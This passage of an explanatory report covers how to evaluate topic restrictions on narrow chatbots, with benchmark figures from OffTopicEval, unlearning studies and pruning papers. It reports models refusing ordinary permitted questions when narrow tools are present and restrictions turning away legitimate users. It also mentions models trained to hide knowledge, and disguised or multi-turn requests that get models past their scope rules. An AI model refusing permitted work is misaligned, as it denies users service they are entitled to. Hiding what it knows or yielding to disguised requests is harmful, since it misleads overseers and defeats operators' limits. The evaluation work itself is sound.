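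*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests for hidden knowledge by comparing how well a model recognizes right answers with how it scores on items it doesn't know. Models trained to hide their knowledge on MMLU questions still scored 0.85 on recognition, against 0.30 for unknown items. A model restricted with circuit breakers, which often make a model output gibberish, scored 0.90, so its knowledge was largely intact. But when the researchers used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown items.

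The comparison with unknown items serves the same purpose as subtracting chance from an exam score. Without it, 0.39 might look like substantial remaining knowledge. The test also showed that removing only cybersecurity knowledge lowered recognition in biology from 0.91 to 0.68. Even when a model scores at the baseline, a little retraining might bring the knowledge back.

### How far results on small models carry

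Rauba and colleagues' experiments show that cutting rank can reduce some abilities more than others, but they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies deploy. The same cut had very different effects on two models with about a billion parameters. A larger model may have more ways to reach the same answer, so cutting a few matrices might do less. Rauba and colleagues caution that a model may spread a computation over several layers, in which case suppressing one layer would not fully remove the ability.

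Small models are also hard to measure on school subjects because, like Delcourt and colleagues' two models, they score close to chance to begin with. Repeating the chemistry experiment on a model that starts at 85% would let the evaluator measure a drop of up to 60 points before the score reached chance. That model's written answers would also be worth marking, and the evaluator could then use a probe for chemistry facts to check whether the knowledge was gone.

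## How is it checked that the intended use still works?

A restriction can harm the intended use by making the model refuse requests it should answer, or by making its answers worse. An evaluator should measure these separately because they have different fixes. For example, loosening a gate's threshold can stop wrongful refusals, but it won't improve answers that the restriction made worse.

A single quality score averaged over all intended requests combines the effects of refusals and lower-quality answers. If refusals count as zero, a model that refuses 10% of intended requests and averages 0.80 on the rest scores 0.72 overall, the same as a model that refuses none and averages 0.72.

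Averaging only over the requests the model answered can hide a drop in accuracy, because models may refuse hard requests more often. Suppose the original model answers 1,000 intended questions and gets 800 right. The restricted model refuses 100 of them, including 80 that the original got wrong, and gets 760 of the other 900 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 84%, up from 80%, although it gives 40 fewer right answers. Comparing both models on those same 900 questions shows that accuracy fell, because the original got 780 of them right, or 87%.

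### A restriction nobody intended

The unrestricted product may also refuse intended requests, so wrongful refusals need a baseline too. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Get in the Way* that making a tool available to a model can stop it from answering easy questions. They wrote 500 questions in ten subjects and paired each subject with a tool for a related job. In one subject, the tool computes definite integrals, but the questions ask for indefinite ones, which it cannot produce. They gave six models every question with and without the tool available, and never instructed them to use or avoid it.

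The models got 98.2% of the questions right without the tool and 63.5% with it. The median model answered only 37% of the indefinite integration questions and 38% of the basic geography questions, although the best model in each subject answered all 50. Grok 4.1 Fast got all 500 right with the tools available, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%.

Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so misuse of the tool doesn't explain its failures. It could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Some models apparently treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may discuss. Adding a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit which questions the model may answer raised Flash-Lite's score to 64% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 38%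 to 84%. But it also reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B used its tools when it needed them, from 94% to 72% of the time.

Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per condition, and their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the six models they tested. Small differences are therefore unreliable, but these weaknesses can hardly explain a 76-point drop.

Many deployed bots have tools, for example to look up an order. If an evaluator compares a restricted bot that has tools with a model that has none, they may attribute refusals caused by the tools to the restriction. This would make the restriction look more harmful on requests within the intended domain and more effective on requests outside it. The baseline should have the same tools, conversation history and system prompt, except for any part of the prompt that implements the restriction.

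The evaluator should also compare the two systems request by request, because total scores don't show which answers changed. When an earlier tool call was already in the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell slightly, from 59.4% to 56.0%. But among the 498 questions it could answer without a tool, it regained 64 answers and lost 81 others. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each question was run only once.

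### When fine-tuning hides the damage

Fine-tuning on good answers to intended requests can hide the harm a restriction does. For example, Yunis and colleagues' fine-tuned model had an average quality score of 0.46 on six kinds of intended task, compared with 0.25 for the original model with a system prompt. Four of the six are scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so part of the gain may come from learning the dataset's style.

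To see the harm, an evaluator needs a control with the same fine-tuning but no restriction. *FineScope* (Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for such a comparison. Its method makes smaller models for particular domains. It starts from about ten example questions, uses a sparse autoencoder to find similar examples in a large collection, and prunes the model by deleting the parts that matter least on those examples. It then fine-tunes what remains on the same kind of data. The pruned models have roughly 30% fewer parameters. The table shows their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

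| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | Pruned and fine-tuned | Change from original | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCoder-CL | 3% | 20% | 11% | +8 points | −9 points |
| Vicuna | 14% | 21% | 13% | −1 point | −8 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 50% | 55% | 49% | −1 point | −6 points |

The pruned models seem to score almost as well as the originals, and MathCoder-CL even improves, but every pruned model scores 6 to 9 points below the control. An operator deciding whether to use the pruned model needs both comparisons, because customers now have the original but could have had the control.

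Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score for reasons that have little to do with the subject. The original MathCoder-CL scored 9% on MMLU's humanities questions, far below the 25% it would get by guessing, probably because many of its replies contained no usable answer. After fine-tuning without pruning, it scored 32%. Much of that increase could come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

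When the restriction consists of training on refusals, the control can be trained on the same requests, with each refusal replaced by the original model's own answer. Both models then train on the same requests for the same number of steps, whereas dropping the refusals would leave the control with less training. A system prompt or a gate involves no training, so the original model is the right control.

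Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied this kind of control to a blocklist restriction. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Their method adds new experts, trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in them, and deletes them before release. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model on the same 250 million tokens as the restricted model, in the same order. With hazardous biology removed, Google's Gemma 4 scored 68.2% on arithmetic word problems, 3.2 points below the original and 4.0 below the control. Comparing with the control instead of the original made little difference here, though they couldn't have known that without running it.

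### What a narrow test leaves out

A model needs more than knowledge of its subject to do its job. Pepper has to understand a misspelled message, add up prices, remember that the customer removed the onions two messages ago, and write the order in the format the kitchen's software accepts. If evaluators only test it with questions about what is on the menu, they could fail to notice that it has lost any of these abilities.

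Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) show in *InstructReplay* how large such a loss can be. They fine-tuned three small models on 9,600 questions and short answers, once about energy and engineering and once about recent biomedical articles. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its reply, fell from 71% to 9%. For example, when given an IFEval prompt to write an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned one wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

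Across the three models and two subjects, scores fell by an average of 45 points on IFEval, 36 on a set of reasoning problems, about 30 on programming and 28 on mathematics. MMLU scores fell by only 0.4 points, probably because Shi and colleagues marked MMLU by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The other tests required written answers, and the models had learned to be brief. Their training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The median length of replies to IFEval prompts fell from 190 words to 20.

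Short replies were only part of the problem. The pass rate fell by 11 points on instructions about length, but by at least 55 points on instructions about structure or particular content. On the reasoning problems, the marking program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%.

These models learned new facts rather than refusals, but the same damage seems likely when a developer trains on thousands of copies of "I cannot answer that" and one-word sentiment labels, because those replies are also very short. The damage would be easy to overlook. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning on German law did not cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training, because scores stayed stable on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests. The legal models may well be fine, but the damage to Shi and colleagues' models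 barely showed on this kind of test.

Much of the damage is avoidable. Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions, then trained the new model to match the original's predictions on those answers while it learned the new facts. The average drop in score on the five general tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models still learned roughly as many facts. A developer building an allowlist can't copy this directly, because training the model to answer general requests would make it less likely to refuse them. Replaying long and varied conversations from the intended domain might work instead, but Shi and colleagues did not test that.

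A broad benchmark can also hide losses close to the blocked subject, as happened with the Harry Potter model. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from three models, MMLU scores fell by 4 to 6 points. Ten subjects in biology and health make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall. If two-thirds of a 5-point drop comes from 15% of the questions, the model loses about 22 points on those and 2 on the rest. The average would look tolerable to someone building a medical assistant, but the model would be much worse for that use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of current unlearning, which makes models safer but sacrifices some good uses of the same abilities.

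### How separable are skills?

How much a restriction must weaken the intended skill depends partly on whether that skill can exist without the others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this with an artificial task in which they controlled how skills depend on each other. The input is a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits indicate which of the later digits matter, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among those is odd or even. Each of four simple tasks uses its own four digits, and a combined task uses all sixteen.

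Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple tasks and the combined task together, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone did. They suggest that a network with broad training first works out the four simple answers and then combines them, so it never has to solve the sixteen-digit problem directly. If so, the network still needs the simple skills to do the combined task. Removing those skills would break the combined task, so a developer who put only that task on the allowlist could destroy the ability they meant to keep.

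Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without reading a broad collection of text. Narrow training also seems to have been enough for Leitão Filho and colleagues' beam-analysis model, which was trained only on beam problems, at least to produce output with a valid structure every time. Michaud and colleagues' experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but not how often it does.

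Even skills that don't depend on each other can share parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two combined tasks that used separate digits, then tried to keep one task and remove the other. They deleted neurons starting with those that mattered least to the task they were keeping. After deleting as many as they could while keeping that task, they could often recover some of the unwanted task with a little retraining. The amount varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

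Continuing to train on the wanted task with a penalty on the weights gave a cleaner separation. The penalty is

*R*(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²),

where each group *g* contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. Because the square root covers a whole group, the penalty tends to push entire neurons to zero instead of shrinking every weight a little. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. So the overlap was not essential to either skill, at least in these small networks.

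They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger model's output probabilities. To make a network that reads only even digits, they started with one that read all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy and required at least 97% on the even ones. Pruning reached that level with fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. It also did better when they specialized language models in Python code by pruning Llama 3.2 1B and briefly retraining it. They call the Python result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model.

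After enough retraining on Python, deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Either the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or the importance measure did not identify them. Tests of a method said to isolate a skill should therefore include random deletion, followed by the same retraining, as a control.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit and language models outside the intended task, so the pruned networks may still read odd digits or write French. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' FineScope paper also reports no scores outside the domain for which each model was tuned. This is reasonable for work on making models more efficient, and they don't claim to restrict anything. But the FineScope results are evidence only about whether utility is preserved. They don't show whether a model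 pruned for mathematics is worse at history, or by how much.

In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) do report scores outside the intended domain. They used 25 sample problems to decide which half of the experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 to keep, and did no retraining. The table shows percentage scores for the full model and three pruned versions.

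| Kept experts for | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate science | Medical exams | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |

Each version kept nearly all of its intended ability. Keeping a random half of the experts instead cut the mathematics score to 8.3, so the choice of experts mattered a lot here. It mattered less in the Python experiment, where retraining could make up for a bad choice. Selecting whole experts may still be too coarse, since *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates specialization in particular neurons within and across experts.

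This pruning restricts the model very unevenly. The mathematics version lost almost all of its ability to do operating-system tasks but still scored nearly three-quarters as well as the full model on programming. The science version kept most of its ability in medicine. Dong and colleagues count this remaining ability as a benefit because they want a cheaper model that still generalizes, but it would be a failure for an allowlist.

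The programming version also shows that the choice of test can mislead an operator about whether the intended use still works. It scored 61.1 on programming problems, only about two points below the full model. But a coding assistant often has to run commands and inspect files as well as write code, and on operating-system tasks this version scored 16.0, compared with 40.5 for the full model. When Dong and colleagues instead used examples of operating-system tasks to choose which half of the experts to keep, the pruned model scored 37.9 on those tasks.

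## How are acceptance and refusal combined into one score?

Each model gets at least two scores, one for acceptance inside the domain and one for refusal outside it, and the model that does better on one often does worse on the other. To rank the models, an evaluator has to decide how many wrongly refused in-domain requests to tolerate for each additional out-of-domain request blocked. Any formula that combines the two scores sets this tradeoff, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

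OffTopicEval, which Lei and colleagues released in September 2025, gives narrow assistants a single "operational safety" score. Its tables also show the separate acceptance and refusal rates, so readers can check what the score adds or leaves out.

### How OffTopicEval works

Each model plays 21 assistants in turn. One answers basic banking questions, another helps patients book appointments, and another screens job applicants. A system prompt gives the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, how to handle attempts to override its rules, and what to say when it refuses. The assistant then gets three sets of questions:

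- 50 intended questions, which GPT-5 wrote for that assistant and three people checked;
- 3,351 outside questions from MMLU, asked plainly and identical for every assistant;
- the same 3,351 questions in disguise, reworded for each assistant to look like part of its job.

A Llama model reworded each question by embedding it in a task the assistant might plausibly handle. Across the English, Chinese and Hindi versions, each model is tested on 3,150 intended, 10,053 plain and 211,113 disguised questions.

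The disguise should change only how a question looks. A second model judged that 98.6% of the disguised questions kept their original meaning. But when five models answered both versions of the banking assistant's questions, their answers to the two versions matched only 73–77% of the time. The rewording may have changed what some questions meant or made them harder to follow.

Let *A* be the acceptance rate on intended questions, *P* the refusal rate on plain outside questions and *D* the refusal rate on disguised ones. The score is the harmonic mean of *A* and the average refusal rate *R*:

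*R* = (*P* + *D*) / 2

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

In English, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B accepted 99.32% of intended questions. It refused 80.42% of plain out-of-domain questions and 35.82% of disguised ones, an average of 58.12%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate, 2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33.

An ordinary average of acceptance and refusal would be 78.72. It differs more from the harmonic mean when the two rates are further apart. For example, a model that refuses everything has an ordinary average of 50 and a harmonic mean of 0. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean so that a high value on one measure can't make up for a very low value on the other.

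The ordinary average also has an advantage, because any model that refuses at random scores 50, however often it refuses. A score of 50 therefore always means that the model can't tell intended requests from outside ones. Under the harmonic mean, a model that refuses at random can score anywhere from 0 to 50.

*SLIM* (2026), which describes a way to merge fine-tuned models, uses the ordinary average to check for wrongful refusals. Its merged Gemma model refused 58.6% of harmful prompts and accepted 94.4% of harmless ones, for an average of 76.5. The harmonic mean would be 72.3. The method ranked fourth of 11 on overall performance whether the safety component was this average or the refusal rate on harmful prompts alone, so the choice of formula doesn't always change a ranking.

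### Scores in 2025

Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. The table shows some of the English results, in percent.

| Model | Weights | Intended accepted | Plain outside refused | Disguised outside refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | closed | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
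| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning | open | 82.1 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 24B | open | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | closed | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | open | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | open | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 15B | open | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
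| Claude 3.5 Haiku | closed | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

Most models refused far fewer disguised questions than plain ones, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more. Perhaps it treated plain exam questions as harmless and disguised ones as attempts to manipulate it.

Lei and colleagues name Mistral 24B as the best open-weight model, but in their tables the reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scores almost nine points higher. They also write that reasoning models consistently refuse fewer plain outside questions and score markedly lower. Of the seven Qwen-3 sizes they tested with and without reasoning, five did score lower with it. The 32-billion-parameter model, for example, fell from 71.6 to 34.2. But the 30-billion-parameter model rose from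 65.1 to 88.6, and the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 50.9 to 78.7.

Lei and colleagues' explanation is that a chain of reasoning makes it easier for a model to justify accepting a disguised request. The two exceptions suggest that training also matters. For those two model sizes, they compared separately trained reasoning and non-reasoning models, while for the other five they switched reasoning on and off within the same model.

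The scores also depend on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plain out-of-domain questions when given only the prompt's first paragraph, 85% when given six of the eight paragraphs, and 71% when given all eight. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a determined user, since Lei and colleagues got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an out-of-domain coding request by disguising it further.

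These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The leaderboard that Lei and colleagues published with their code in October 2025 includes no models from 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models concerns other kinds of boundary, such as the limits on security agents in ScopeBench, for which Caldwell and colleagues report rule-following and ability separately.

### Printed scores that do not follow the formula

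In Lei and colleagues' main table, every English score matches the value calculated from the three rates beside it, but eight of the Chinese and Hindi scores do not. All eight are for the Gemma and Phi models.

| Model | Chinese, printed | Chinese, by the formula | Hindi, printed | Hindi, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.3 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.9 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 54.5 |
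| Phi-4 15B | 50.1 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 75.3 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 58.3 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 59.1 |

These errors affect Lei and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma 3 12B "collapses" in Chinese and Hindi. By the formula, its score in Chinese is about the same as its English score of 39.5, and its score in Hindi is 15 points higher. Gemma 3 27B does get worse, from 63.8 in English to 45.1 in Chinese, but the drop is much smaller than in the printed scores. The version published at the ICLR 2026 conference still has the wrong figures.

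Six of the eight printed scores are within 0.6 points of what the formula gives if *R* includes only the disguised questions. These six may have been calculated with an earlier definition of the score. Readers can find such mistakes only because the table also gives the separate rates.

### After one failure, and after a reminder

OffTopicEval's score is based on single questions, but people usually send a chatbot several messages. Lei and colleagues therefore began a conversation with the human resources assistant using a disguised question that the model had already answered, then asked other questions outside its domain. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Across the five models tested, refusal of disguised questions fell by 25 to 66 percentage points. Refusal of plain questions fell by at least 19 points in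 three models and barely changed in Mistral and Gemma.

Some of this may come from having any earlier messages, because refusal also weakened in some models when the conversation began with intended questions. Whatever the cause, a user who gets past the restriction once may find the next attempt easier, and the score does not reflect that.

To improve refusal, Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each user message. With *query grounding*, the model restates the request in its shortest form and then decides whether to answer. With *prompt grounding*, the model is told to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Both reminders require an explicit yes or no before the answer, which may account for part of their effect. The table gives English results, with scores recomputed from the separate acceptance and refusal rates.

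| Model | Accepted, no reminder | Accepted, query | Accepted, prompt | Score, no reminder | Score, query | Score, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 53.9 | 77.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 65.1 | 82.9 | 91.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 88.5 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 | 90.8 | 84.4 | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 | 92.7 | 37.1 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
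| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 81.9 | 56.6 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 |

Prompt grounding raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and lowered its acceptance by only about a point. Gemma's acceptance fell by 37 points and Flash-Lite's by 40, though Lei and colleagues describe the changes in acceptance as minor. Mistral's acceptance rose in English but fell from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

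Lei and colleagues had less success when they changed the models themselves. They fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions from ten assistant scenarios, half within the intended domain and half outside it. Afterwards, Qwen-3 4B accepted almost every in-domain question but refused only 3% of plain out-of-domain ones, down from 60%, and its score fell from 51 to 9. Shifting the activations of three small models raised their scores by 3 to 17 points for both assistants tested. For the appointment assistant, though, Ministral 8B's acceptance fell from 77% to 65% while its score rose from 55 to 67.

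### Similar scores for very different assistants

Mistral 24B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have almost the same score, 80.0 and 79.9. Mistral refused 27% of intended questions and 76% of disguised out-of-domain questions, while Flash-Lite refused 3% and 37%. A shop would probably prefer Flash-Lite, but an operator for whom any out-of-domain answer is a serious problem might prefer Mistral.

The harmonic mean gives acceptance and refusal equal weight. A more general version lets the operator choose the weight *w* on acceptance:

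score = 1 / (*w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*R*).

Setting *w* = 0.5 gives Lei and colleagues' formula, which scores Mistral at 80.0 and Qwen-3 235B at 77.8. With *w* = 0.6, Qwen leads by 81.3 to 78.5. The order changes at a weight of about 0.55, so the ranking of these two models mostly reflects the choice of weight, which has little to do with either model.

The harmonic mean penalizes a very low rate only if that rate enters it directly. Lei and colleagues first take an ordinary average of the refusal rates on plain and disguised questions, so doing well on plain questions can make up for failing on disguised ones. A model that accepted every intended question, refused every plain outside question and answered every disguised one would score 66.7, but the harmonic mean of all three rates would be 0. With that three-rate mean, Llama 3.3 70B would fall from 53.9 to 11.5, and GPT-OSS 120B would overtake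 Qwen-3 235B, by 59.5 to 54.5.

Averaging over assistants also hides failures. If 20 assistants were perfect and the remaining one answered every outside question, leaving the company that runs it with no restriction at all, average refusal would still be 95.2% and the score 97.6, slightly above that of Claude Opus 4.1.

Real differences between assistants can be almost this large. Llama 3.3 70B refused 69% of disguised questions as the human resources assistant but only 4.2% on average across all 21 assistants. If both figures come from the same set-up, the other 20 refused about 1% on average. An evaluator should therefore report the worst assistant's result as well as the mean.

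Even a single refusal rate can be hard to interpret. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested newer models on biology prompts with different levels of risk. GPT-5.5 refused 66% of them overall, but it refused more of the benign prompts (59%) than the borderline ones (50%). Models can also differ in which prompts they refuse. DeepSeek R1 was somewhat less likely to refuse a prompt that an Anthropic model had refused, and this negative correlation held for all four Anthropic models tested.

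Finally, OffTopicEval's score doesn't measure answer quality. Its intended questions are multiple choice with the correct answers marked, but a model that accepts a question and gets it wrong receives the same credit as one that gets it right.

### Most refusals may hit legitimate users

OffTopicEval measures acceptance and refusal rates on separate sets of questions, so its score is the same whether out-of-domain requests make up half of a bot's traffic or one in a thousand requests. This makes models easier to compare, but an operator also needs to know how many customers a restriction will affect.

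Suppose 95% of messages are legitimate, and the bot accepts 95% of those and refuses 90% of outside requests. The harmonic mean of those two rates is 92.4%. In 10,000 messages, the bot wrongly refuses 475 of the 9,500 legitimate ones and correctly refuses 450 of the 500 outside requests. More than half of its 925 refusals are therefore of legitimate messages.

In general, if *q* is the share of messages that are legitimate, the share of refusals that are wrong is

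*q*(1 − *A*) / [*q*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *q*)*R*].

In the example, the bot would have to accept about 99.5% of legitimate messages to bring the share of wrong refusals below 10% without changing the refusal rate for outside messages. Raising that rate to 100% would barely help, since 475 of 975 refusals would still be wrong.

The two best models in OffTopicEval have scores less than half a point apart, but they would make very different errors. Given the same traffic and only plain outside requests, Claude Opus 4.1 would wrongly refuse about 18 legitimate messages in 10,000, or 4% of all its refusals, and answer about 24 outside requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro would wrongly refuse about 498 legitimate messages, or half of its refusals, and answer about one outside request.

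A change can raise the score and still leave the operator worse off. Prompt grounding raised Phi-4's score by more than 16 points. With 95% legitimate traffic, it would also turn away about 1,020 more customers per 10,000 messages, and it would block only about 260 more outside requests even if all of them were disguised. In that case, prompt grounding is worth using only if answering an outside request harms the operator at least about four times as much as turning away a customer. If the outside requests were plain, the harm would have to be almost 14 times as great.

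Some evaluations use measures that do depend on the mix of requests. Chua and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged requests that are off topic), recall (the share of off-topic requests that the detector flags), and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For the bot in the example, F1 falls from 0.92 when half of the messages are legitimate to 0.63 when 95% are, with no change in the bot. An F1 from a balanced test set can therefore make a gate look much better than it will be in use.

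Operators can estimate the mix of in-domain and out-of-domain requests from their logs after launch, but it may change. When someone publishes a trick for getting free coding help, as happened with Pepper, out-of-domain requests may suddenly become far more common. The calculation is simple enough to repeat for several mixes.

### Trade-off curves and minimum requirements

Many restrictions have a setting that controls how strict they are, such as a gate's threshold. Testing several settings gives a curve of refusal against acceptance, and operators can choose a point on it.

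Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, built such a setting for system prompts and tested it on a smaller sample of OffTopicEval, with 50 intended and 50 outside questions per assistant. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a numerical score. They compute these scores once with the assistant's own system prompt (*z*) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" (*z*₀). The model then chooses its next token using

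*z* + α(*z* − *z*₀).

At α = 0, the system prompt has its normal effect. A higher α amplifies that effect. The table gives results for α = 0, 1 and 2, in that order.

| Model | Intended accepted (%) | Outside refused, plain and disguised averaged (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99, 73, 44 | 10, 38, 56 | 18, 50, 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53, 36, 25 | 50, 60, 74 | 52, 45, 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89, 84, 75 | 39, 51, 63 | 54, 64, 69 |
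| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90, 80, 73 | 35, 49, 61 | 50, 61, 66 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80, 66, 61 | 32, 49, 54 | 46, 56, 57 |

The paper's table shows acceptance falling with each increase in α in all five models, although its text describes acceptance as stable or even rising at higher α. Llama 3.1 8B accepts 73% of intended questions at α = 1 and 44% at α = 2, but its combined score is about the same at both, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either setting.

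The curve also allows a fairer comparison between models. When each accepts about 73–75% of intended questions, Llama refuses 38% of outside ones, while the two larger Qwen models refuse 61–63%. The larger Qwen models are clearly better here at distinguishing intended questions from outside ones, although none of these settings is good enough for a shop.

Other studies also show the trade-off. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which restricts models that take images as well as text, reports a combined score and plots refusal against wrongful refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) gives separate refusal rates for benign and harmful prompts at each stage of training, so readers can see whether one improved at the expense of the other.

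If a system has only one setting, the evaluator can still check whether another system beats it on both measures. In OffTopicEval's English results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B on acceptance and on both kinds of refusal, so Gemini is the better choice whatever the weights. Neither Claude Opus 4.1 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the other on every measure, so choosing between them requires judging which errors are worse. When evaluators reduce a curve to a single number like AUROC, that number also reflects settings that wrongly refuse too many requests to be usable.

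Operators who know what they can tolerate may do better to set a minimum for each measure. A strength on one measure then can't make up for a weakness on another, and the operator doesn't have to decide how to weight the measures. For example, if an operator requires at least 95% acceptance, 95% refusal of plain outside questions and 95% refusal of disguised ones, only Claude Opus 4.1 passes among the 26 models in Lei and colleagues' English results.

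But a minimum can make a tiny difference look important. Gemini 2.5 Pro fails this test because it accepted 995 of 1,050 intended questions (94.76%), three fewer than it needed to pass. Reporting the margin and its uncertainty along with the verdict would show how close the result was.

Checking minimums for each assistant also requires more questions than OffTopicEval has. Even if an assistant accepts all 50 of its intended questions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its wrongful refusal rate is 5.8%. To support the 99.5% acceptance rate from the traffic example, an evaluator would need about 600 independent intended questions per assistant, with no wrongful refusals.

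## Which restriction methods score best in side-by-side tests?

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own models, requests and refusal detector. Yunis and colleagues compared six restriction methods on the same tasks. In one of their main tests, fine-tuning produced the best answers and blocked almost no intended requests, but it let through most out-of-domain requests of kinds absent from training. A probe on the model's activations blocked nearly all of those requests, but it also blocked almost a fifth of intended ones.

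In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) called fine-tuning "quite poor" and circuit breakers promising. After testing more models, they changed their advice. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, they recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe, at least for developers who have varied examples of requests to refuse.

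### Tasks and models

Most of the requests come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks. Seven categories could be used for training: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarization, text completion, story composition, dialogue generation, and program execution, in which the model works out what a described function returns. Three more were used mainly for testing: question answering, school mathematics, and general instructions.

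Each category contains about 6,000 to 94,000 examples, but a training run normally used 2,048 requests from the intended domain and 2,048 from outside it, with each set divided equally among its categories. When there were six categories to refuse, each supplied about 340 examples.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, IBM's Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the detailed experiments used only Mistral.

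### How the six methods work

The simplest method uses only a system prompt that names the accepted tasks and gives the refusal sentence, "I cannot answer that." The other five methods keep this prompt and add something to it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset supplies the answers to intended requests, and the reply to every outside request is the refusal sentence. Training minimizes

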